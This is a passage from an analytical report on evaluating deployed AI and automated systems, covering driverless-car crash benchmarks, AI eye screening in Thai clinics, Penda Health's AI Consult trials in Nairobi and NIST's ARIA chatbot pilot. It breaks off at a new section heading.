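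These percentages don't show how dangerous inattention is, because drivers also look away when nothing goes wrong. Hankey and colleagues give the example of checking the mirrors, which would appear in many crashes simply because drivers do it all the time. They therefore also coded a random sample of 20,000 stretches of ordinary driving, covering every driver in the study. Suppose drivers were holding a phone in 10% of crashes and 5% of ordinary driving. The odds of holding a phone would be 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111 in crashes and 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 in ordinary driving, so the odds ratio would be 2.1. Police files lack the data needed to calculate the figure for ordinary driving. Even with that figure, the comparison shows only an association, since people who use their phones at the wheel may also drive faster.

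### Turning human driving into a standard

Researchers need a human crash rate per million miles to compare automated cars with people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives one from US government statistics by dividing 6.7 million police-reported crashes a year by 3.2 trillion miles, which gives about 2.1. This is less than a third of the rate of police-level crashes in either recording study.

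Several differences contribute to the gap. The national figure counts a collision between two cars as one crash, but both drivers have been in a crash, so the rate per driver is higher. The 100-Car researchers recruited young people and people who drove a lot to record more crashes. Their study also included little rural driving and nobody over 75 (Virginia Tech, 2005). The 271 SHRP 2 crashes are those that looked serious enough to report, whether or not anyone reported them.

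Crash rates vary even more across types of driving. FMCSA's *Two Years of Human Truck Driving Performance Data*, a US government tool for developers of transport systems, records 3,781 observed crashes over 3.44 billion miles of truck driving, or about 1.1 per million miles. A company's automated cars could look dangerous compared with the truckers but excellent compared with the volunteers in Washington. Researchers therefore adjust the human rate to match the kind of crash and road being evaluated.

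Correcting for under-reported human crashes can reverse a result. An automated fleet that logs every scrape might have 4 crashes per million miles, while police records show 3 for human drivers in the same city, so the fleet looks worse. If the police hear about only half of human crashes, the human rate is 6 and the fleet's is a third lower. If the researcher multiplies by 5.5, the ratio of all crashes to reported ones in the 100-Car study, the human rate becomes 16.5 and the fleet's is 76% lower. The 100-Car count includes tyre strikes, so this last comparison is fair only if the fleet logs them too.

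Matching on place and road works by weighting. Say human drivers crash 6 times per million miles on city streets and twice on freeways, and do 30% of their driving on city streets. Their overall rate is 3.2. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving on city streets should be compared with people who drove the same mix, whose rate would be 4.8:

(0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 4.8 crashes per million miles

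Severity also matters, because an automated car could avoid serious crashes and still have many minor ones. Researchers usually calculate separate rates for crashes that injure someone and crashes reported to the police.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has compared its cars' crash record with that of human drivers. A 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues, a team led by Waymo researchers, covered 7.1 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), summarises the results as 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the team corrected for vehicle type,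 road type and under-reporting.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell most. Single-vehicle crashes that injured someone also fell significantly.

The correction for unreported crashes is the easiest part of the human benchmark to dispute, since nobody has a full count of them. Insurance claims partly avoid this problem, because people often claim for damage that they never report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers in general. These are liability claims, made by other people against the car's insurer, so they leave out many crashes in which someone else was at fault.

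The average over all drivers may also be too low a standard for Waymo, because it includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. The insurance study therefore also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These percentages imply that people in the newer cars made roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

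This doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The right benchmark depends on whose driving the taxi replaces. If its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, the average driver is a reasonable choice. If they would have hailed a car, people who drive for a living are a better one. Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a benchmark of this kind in 2023 from recordings of human ride-hail drivers.

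A company that evaluates its own product has an obvious interest in the result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* offers some outside support by using the crash reports that US regulators require from every operator of automated cars. It compares the mix of crash types and needs no mileage figures. If one type falls by more than crashes overall, its share of all crashes must shrink. For example, suppose intersection crashes make up 30% of human crashes. If they fall by 90% while all crashes fall by 60%, their new share is:

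30% × (0.10 ÷ 0.40) = 7.5%

The shares in the federal reports agree in direction with Waymo's results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. They cannot confirm the size of the reduction, because the same mix of crashes could occur at any overall rate.

The comparisons also apply only to the places where Waymo has driven. The insurance study covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, none of which gets much snow. In Brunswik's terms, Waymo has sampled a particular set of situations, and 56.7 million miles of driving in them provide little evidence about how it would perform in a Buffalo winter.

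### How many miles without a crash are enough

Injuries are common enough to compare over tens of millions of miles, but deaths are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A company whose cars have never killed anyone could still have an underlying fatal-crash rate above that if its cars have driven too few miles to tell.

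If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving n miles without one is:

probability of no crash = e^(−rate × n)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record of that length would be less than 5% likely. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives:

rate × n = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so upper limit ≈ 3/n

After a million miles without a crash, a fleet's crash rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles, which is above the national police-reported rate for human drivers. A fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper limit on its fatal crash rate down to 1.34 per 100 million miles, the US figure for 2022. Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. If a fleet had driven that far without a fatal crash, the upper limit would be 1.76 per 100 million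 miles, still above the human range.

A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 224 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. One fatal crash raises the upper limit on the rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the company would need about 354 million miles to show the same thing.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because companies keep changing the software. Miles driven by an old version are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike in situations that lead to fatal crashes. The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude about a chatbot's rare failures from a sample of conversations that contains none.

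### Near-crashes as a substitute

Near-crashes are much more common than crashes. The 100-Car study recorded about nine for every crash of any kind and 51 for every police-reported crash. If near-crashes have the same causes as crashes, and the ratio between them is stable, researchers could use them to estimate a crash rate from far fewer miles of driving. These conditions are disputed. SHRP2's *Safety NDS Research Reports* (2012) describes four projects that the programme commissioned to examine the statistical relationship between near-collisions and collisions.

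Some evidence supports using near-crashes. Drivers were inattentive before most near-crashes and most crashes, and drowsiness contributed to 10% of near-crashes and 12% of crashes. Unlike crashes, near-crashes also show how a driver avoided a collision.

However, the ratio in the 100-Car data depends heavily on the type of conflict.

| Conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
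| With the vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| With the vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| With an object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| With a vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |

Half of all near-crashes involved the vehicle ahead, but only about a fifth of crashes did. A safety feature that prevented half the near-crashes with the vehicle ahead would therefore cut total near-crashes by 25%, even if it did not help drivers who left the road on their own. In crashes with the vehicle ahead, that vehicle had nearly always stopped, while in near-crashes it was usually still moving.

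Dingus and colleagues point out that minor contacts distort the ratios of near-crashes to crashes, and that police-reported crashes give more consistent ratios. Their defence is reasonable, since 18 of the 24 single-vehicle crashes were light contacts or tyre strikes. But counting only police-reported crashes leaves 12 with complete data, which is too few to show that any ratio is stable, and the ratio still ranges from 6 near-crashes per crash for obstacles to 95 for the vehicle ahead.

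Near-crash counts also depend on how hard researchers look for near-crashes. The 100-Car and SHRP 2 studies found nearly the same number of crashes per million miles, but the 100-Car study found five times as many near-crashes. Much of this difference is probably due to how the researchers searched, because the SHRP 2 team concentrated on finding crashes and said that many near-crashes remained undetected. An automated car that logs every hard stop would look worse than human drivers whose near-crashes were missed.

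The definition of a near-crash is a problem for automated cars because it requires someone to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre. If a car fails to detect a cyclist and misses her by luck, and she doesn't notice either, Dingus and colleagues would record a less serious "proximity" event. If a car brakes hard for a shadow and is nearly hit from behind, they would record a near-crash. A count of near-crashes could therefore favour the car that is worse at detecting hazards. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes estimated from human drivers also may not hold for a machine that reacts faster and makes different mistakes.

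### Simulated pedestrians

Another way to reduce the miles of test driving needed is to simulate the people automated cars encounter. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study*, tested whether a language model that can also interpret video would cross a road as people do. They compared the model with people in a staged experiment. Twenty volunteers in Japan stood beside a closed-off track while a real automated car approached at up to 20 km/h, and walked across when they judged it safe. The car either stopped or drove on, and it showed a red or green light strip, a pair of animated eyes, or no signal, which made six conditions.

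Two weeks earlier, the volunteers had answered questions about their background, personality and views on automated cars. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since overtaken by much stronger ones, to play a "persona" based on each volunteer. Pasting in the raw answers worked badly, and one persona registered the green light but did not cross because its neuroticism score was low. They then had a model rewrite the answers as a description of how each person makes decisions.

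The approaching car was filmed from five spots 0.8 metres apart so that the personas could move. Every second, the model received a clip from its current spot and chose its next action. If it moved forward, the next clip came from the next spot. Each group of 20 made 120 crossings.

On average, people began to cross after 5.07 seconds and personas after 5.25, a difference that chance could easily explain. But people's times varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.67 seconds compared with 0.72 for personas. Safety depends on unusual pedestrians as well as average ones. If the times followed a bell curve, which they did only loosely, about 3% of people would step out within two seconds, compared with about 3 in a million personas. A developer who tested a car on these personas would hardly ever see it encounter an impatient pedestrian.

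Although the averages were similar, people and personas crossed at significantly different times when the car stopped and showed the animated eyes. Two of the 20 people thought the eyes showed where the car would go next, while the other 18 thought they showed that it had noticed the pedestrian. Three weren't sure whether a green light was meant for them or for the car. The personas showed neither kind of confusion. They were also more confident in their decisions, at 4.53 out of 5 against 3.50 for people, and every persona gave its own behaviour the top score for being genuine.

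Gui and colleagues recommend using personas to plan a field study and find faults in its procedure, but think the study itself still needs real people. Stronger models may produce more varied behaviour, but researchers would still need recordings of people to tell whether the variation is realistic. Of five researchers who run field studies and saw the results, only two said they would use personas to support their own. Staged crossings have a similar weakness to a lesser degree, because the volunteers knew that a car was coming and that an experimenter could stop it by remote control. Only recordings of ordinary streets would show someone stepping off a kerb while looking at a phone.

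## Nurses and clinicians using AI in working clinics

To find out why a nurse keeps photographing the same eye, researchers have to watch people work and ask them about it, because the clinic's software would not show the reason. Two teams have done this with medical AI, one with nurses who screen for eye disease in Thailand and one with clinicians in Nairobi. Researchers also measured accuracy or errors in both places, so we can compare these measurements with what the observers saw.

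### Google's eye-screening model on stored photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, half of whom work in Bangkok. Its national programme aimed to screen at least 60% of diabetic patients but had never reached 50% in a year, partly because too few people were trained to read photographs of the retina.

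Google had a model that graded photographs of the retina and did nothing else. According to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, it performed on par with eye doctors in 2016, and in 2018 Google's partner Verily obtained a CE mark, the European approval for medical devices. The technology is now old, but few systems since then have had both their accuracy and their daily use examined so closely.

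In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues ran the model on stored photographs of 7,517 patients from the Thai programme. The model flagged 97% of the photographs that showed at least moderate disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 96% of the others (its specificity). The nurses, technicians and doctors who normally grade these photographs flagged 74% and cleared 98%.

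These figures slightly overstate the performance of both the model and the human graders. A panel of specialists had settled the correct answer mainly where the model and the human grader disagreed. When the researchers estimated what the panel would have said about all the photographs, sensitivity fell to 86% for the model and 61% for the human graders. They had also left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs (15%) because the model, the human grader or both had found them impossible to grade. They acknowledged that leaving these out may have inflated the model's performance. Researchers using stored photographs can exclude the ones that can't be graded, but a clinic still has to care for those patients.

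### Eight months of watching nurses

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. This was a field study but not quite naturalistic observation, because Google had brought the system to the clinics to test it.

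The team also documented how screening worked without AI. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Results typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually waited days for advice. Most nurses felt they could recognise disease but not judge how severe it was.

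The nurses had hopes for the system that an accuracy test would not have revealed. Some wanted to learn from it, and others wanted to use its results as proof for doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse told the researchers.

The main problem began with poor lighting, because nurses often took photographs in dim rooms and some came out blurred or with dark areas. The model's designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold rather than guess. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. A later review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, gives a range of 8% to 39%.

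Patients whose photographs were rejected were referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated by rejections when they thought the eye looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because the system sent every photograph to Google's servers for grading. Nurses were used to screening dozens of patients an hour. One nurse said that patients had arrived by 6 a.m. but the clinic screened only ten of them in its first two hours.

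The system helped when it worked. It could give a result in under ten minutes, and nurses could refer a patient with signs of disease straight away. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

Poor photographs are also a problem outside Thailand. In another eye-screening study, reported by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of photographs taken in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in specialist clinics. A few showed an eyelid or the curtains. Only 58% of the primary care patients had a follow-up appointment, compared with 80% of those in specialist clinics, so when a system refers people too readily, many of them may go without follow-up.

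### How the system could be 94.7% accurate and still fail patients

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a prospective study, which enrolled patients first and then followed what happened. The analysis included 7,651 patients at nine sites in the Thai programme. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Its sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image as a precaution, and its specificity was about the same as theirs.

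The contrast with what Beede's team saw probably comes from what each study measured rather than from a better model. The prospective study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, and Beede and colleagues published in April 2020, so the two overlapped or nearly did. The prospective study measured accuracy, the share of the system's judgements that were correct. Accuracy does not include how long the patient waited, whether the nurse needed four attempts at the photograph, or whether the patient could afford the trip to a specialist.

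Rejected photographs can also disappear from an accuracy figure. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, the system rejects the photographs of 210 of them, and it is right about 94.7% of the rest:

790 × 0.947 = 748 people with a correct result

That is 75% of the people who came, although the system was right in 94.7% of the cases it judged. In the 2022 study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred because of signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. The researchers had excluded anyone whose eyes could not be photographed at all.

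*Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the 2022 study, accepts the accuracy results but likewise says it is more valuable to know how the AI affects the delivery of care. One question it lists as unanswered is whether patients are more likely to attend their referral if they get an immediate result. Chatbots that give medical advice to the public raise the same problem. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots did much better alone than when volunteers asked the questions.

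### A background check on clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship and often has no specialist to consult. In early 2024, Penda gave its clinicians an AI tool that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

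Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o, a since-superseded OpenAI model, checks what has been entered. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

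Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians in each clinic. After a few resigned, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues call this a quality improvement study, but the random assignment also makes it a randomised trial. They report 39,849 visits in total, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

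AI Consult ran in "shadow mode" for the clinicians without the tool, checking their notes and storing its warnings but never displaying them. This let the researchers compare the warnings that clinicians with the tool saw with those the other group would have seen, which is not possible with ordinary usage records.

### Warnings that clinicians ignored

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of at least one part of the record still gave a red warning. In the first weeks, that share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who could not.

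The stored data showed the problem but not its cause, so Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found part of it. So many clinicians were using the tool at once that it had become slow to respond, and its advice often arrived after the clinician had made a decision. Testing before the launch had not revealed this. Engineers rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average.

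Another cause was that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so a warning about the prescription came too late. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit. It also had respected colleagues promote the tool, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with everyone else's.

The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, so some had apparently learned to avoid common mistakes. But among the clinicians who ignored the most warnings, the rate rose again towards the end.

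The error rates changed over the same period. Korom and colleagues had physicians grade a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month, before coaching | Next seven weeks, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
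| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. In the first month, the intervals for diagnosis and treatment include zero, so a researcher who stopped after that month could have concluded that the tool did not improve either.

Penda made the software faster and adjusted its warnings at around the same time as the coaching. Everyone with the tool got all of these changes, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

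The relative reductions also hide how common errors were. Korom and colleagues estimate that one treatment error was avoided for every 13.9 visits, which is 7.2 errors per 100 visits. If that is a reduction of 12.7%, the original rate must have been:

7.2 ÷ 0.127 = about 57 errors per 100 visits

With the tool it was still about 49. The same calculation for diagnosis gives a fall from about 35 to 29 per 100.

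These high numbers partly reflect how strictly the physicians graded, and the physicians often disagreed. Their kappa on whether a visit contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29, far below the agreement between coders of sound recordings. They also saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end, notes in the AI Consult group were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only started writing it down when prompted would seem to have improved. This could explain some of the large drop in history-taking errors, but it is less likely to explain better choices of medicine.

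Model graders may be even more likely than physicians to favour notes that another model has already checked. GPT-4.1's grades of the visits showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' grades. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also found that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other.

### Whether patients got better

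All 36 clinicians who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave, but patients reported little difference. In phone calls about a week after their visit, 3.8% of patients treated by clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. Chance could easily explain the gap, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the call.

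Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients who received medicines that physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek help elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were content when they got the medicine they felt they needed.

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

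Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

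The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

Process measures did improve. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4%.

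Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results may be closer to what other clinics would get by simply switching it on. But the trial began four days after that rollout ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it before. If they kept the good habits they learned from it, the trial would understate the benefit.

### What workplace observation costs and where it can mislead

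Visits like these are slow. Beede's team spent eight months on 11 clinics in two provinces, while Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had tested stored photographs from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. The difference in coverage could matter, since the human graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 91% between regions. The time these visits take may be one reason such research is rare. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI in which only 5% used real patient data, let alone observed anyone at work.

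Penda is also an unusual place to study. It is a private urban network that audits its clinicians, and earlier automatic reminders and other work to improve quality had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more where care is worse. But it might help less in a clinic with nobody to shadow clinicians and discover that the software is slow.

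Both teams had an interest in the result. According to Experientia's *Google Health’s human-centred observational study on AI’s real-world problems*, all but one of the Thai observation study's authors worked at Google, and the other worked at a Bangkok hospital. OpenAI funded the 2025 Penda study, selected the physicians who graded the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several other authors worked for Penda. The Gates Foundation paid for the later trial. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice for it but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the trial's researchers held stock options in Penda.

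Beede and colleagues worked for the developer and still published findings that embarrassed it. Their employment also gave them access and let them act on what they saw. During the study they changed the procedure so that an eye specialist reviewed each ungradable photograph together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. An outside observer could only have recommended this change. But employees may look for problems their company can fix, such as a threshold or a slow server, and spend less time on whether the clinic needed the product. Nurses may also be more polite about a system when its makers are present.

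Observers can also misinterpret what they see. Many of the photo rejections that frustrated the nurses were probably justified, though an observer could take the frustration as a sign that the model was too strict. In the 2019 test, specialists reviewed a sample of photographs on which the model and the human grader disagreed about gradability, and they sided with the model 71% of the time. Having a second person interpret the same notes, as psychologists do with sound recordings, would catch some misreadings, but not if both people work from the same interviews and never see the photographs.

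A single vivid case can mislead in the same way. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that AI Consult had prompted her to listen to a baby's heart, which led to the diagnosis of a defect she would otherwise have missed. Someone who interviewed only her might expect a clear fall in treatment failures. She also said she found the recommendations helpful about half the time.

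Findings about an AI system go out of date quickly, sometimes during the study itself. Penda's engineers changed AI Consult in the first month because of what they saw, so observations from January did not describe the tool clinicians were using in March. By the time Korom and colleagues published, OpenAI had released stronger models than the one they tested. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" for this reason.

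Findings about the clinics stay relevant longer than findings about the model, because a new model does not improve the lighting or shorten the journey to a specialist. In 2026, six years after Beede and colleagues published their study, *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* cited the connection failures in Thailand as a reason to divide the work between two models. A small model in the clinic sorts the photographs, and a larger one online grades only those that need it. The paper tested this design on a public collection of stored photographs, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a dark room with patients queuing from 6 a.m.

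## Volunteers given set tasks with a chatbot

The nurses in Thailand and the clinicians in Nairobi saw whichever patients came in, so researchers could rarely compare how two of them handled the same problem. Giving every volunteer the same task makes that comparison possible. This method falls between a benchmark and observation, since the researcher picks the tasks but the volunteers word their own requests and interpret the answers. A US government pilot and a British medical trial both measured how much the volunteers affected the results.

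### Three ways of testing one chatbot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of a programme of the same name run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five organisations submitted seven chatbots, each built for at least one of three scenarios: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning a meal, or planning a trip. NIST chose these as harmless stand-ins for riskier situations. A spoiler, for example, represents private or dangerous information that a chatbot should withhold.

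NIST tested the chatbots at three levels. In "model testing", an engineer ran a fixed script. The meal-planning script in NIST's (2025) pilot report has eight messages, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They include requests for a vegetarian version, a version for under $50, a version for someone with coeliac disease and one that is "the more raw, the better".

In "red teaming", 51 testers tried to make the chatbots break their rules, for instance by getting the travel planner to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In "field testing", 19 ordinary users first chatted about any topic they liked. They then planned a meal around their own dietary needs or preferences, planned a trip, and asked about a TV series. They could send as many messages as they wanted and filled in a questionnaire after each task.

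The pilot report gives example scores for three of the chatbots. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the chatbot does its job badly or unreliably.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Adversarial testers | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

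The travel planner and the TV guide looked worse with ordinary users than with the script, while the meal planner looked much better, so the scripted results alone would have been misleading about all three chatbots.

### How the answers became a score

The scores come from two kinds of evidence. Seven trained annotators read 508 conversations from the pilot and answered questions about them, such as whether the information was out of date. The testers gave their own opinions in the questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined the two in a "measurement tree", in which each score summarises the scores beneath it.

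NIST first converted every answer to the 0–10 scale. On a question with seven points, a top rating of 7 apparently became a risk of 0, a 6 became 1.67, and a 4 became 5. The meal planner's score with ordinary users then took three steps:

users' opinions = median of 1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59 = 2.03

annotators' judgements = mean of their scores on seven questions = 3.56

ordinary-user score = (2.03 + 3.56) ÷ 2 = 2.80

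The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so averaging cannot hide a bad result at one level. But the meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from a script about one barbecue. Greenberg and colleagues note that the planner's high scripted scores came from small samples.

The choice between median and mean can change the results considerably. Ordinary users typically gave the TV guide a middling 4 out of 7 for being helpful, complete and satisfying, but strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. The median of their five scores is 5.00, while the mean is 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the ordinary-user score from 4.29 to 3.46, below the adversarial testers' score. The TV guide's "risk" with ordinary users therefore came largely from people finding it unhelpful, possibly because it withheld too much in order to avoid spoilers.

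Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient" (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). Readers can use the tree to look beneath the overall score, and they need to do so for the TV guide.

### What the scores can be compared with

These scores can't be used to rank the three chatbots. Each had a different task, a different script and different rules to break, so a 6.30 for meals and a 2.88 for travel do not show that the meal planner is the worse product. The scores are also reported without margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues say they presented the results as descriptions of three model-task pairs to keep readers from ranking the models.

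It makes more sense to compare the levels for a single chatbot, but the table above isn't quite a fair comparison either. The fixed prompts had no human user to fill in a questionnaire, so their scores come only from annotators. Annotators also answered two extra questions about the ordinary users' conversations. Scores on one of these, about superfluous information, were almost identical for all three chatbots (7.41, 7.42 and 7.42), so we can probably learn little from it about any of them. Removing the questionnaires and then the extra questions gives the following.

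| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Ordinary users, annotators only | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary users, annotators on the same five questions | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Each difference is still in the same direction, but the TV guide's gap shrinks from 2.00 points to 0.59, which could easily be noise with so few testers.

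The meal planner's gap hardly changes. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on single automated prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first cannot explain much, because annotators also gave the ordinary users' conversations low risk scores. The other two are harder to separate. Several scripted messages begin like replies, with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", and a chatbot that received one of these on its own would have had no earlier message to connect it to.

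The annotators' judgements are uncertain too. When judging whether a chatbot had broken one of its rules, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. A chatbot could break a rule by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing prohibited information, which must have made some cases hard to judge.

### NIST's "field testing" and its new manual

NIST defines field testing as people interacting with an application in realistic settings, meaning use that *might* occur in the real world. In its earlier plan for the pilot, NIST more openly called these "pseudo-real world conditions".

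This report classes the NIST study as staged use because NIST enrolled the testers, gave them goals to imagine having, and had them use a chatbot submitted for testing. The testers had more freedom than volunteers in most experiments, since they chose their own TV series, meal and destination. But they didn't have to eat the meal. The questionnaire asked how likely they were to cook it, and they could answer "very likely" without checking whether they had the ingredients.

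In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for evaluators to use in planning. NIST's earlier report on the pilot, which described one exercise, listed several faults to fix. The most important is probably that staff decided which questions measured "validity and reliability" only after testing ended. NIST wants to make this decision at the design stage in future, and is also working on weights for the questions and on margins of error.

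The manual is one of several recent NIST documents on the subject. Another, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026 draft), proposes a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own goals.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

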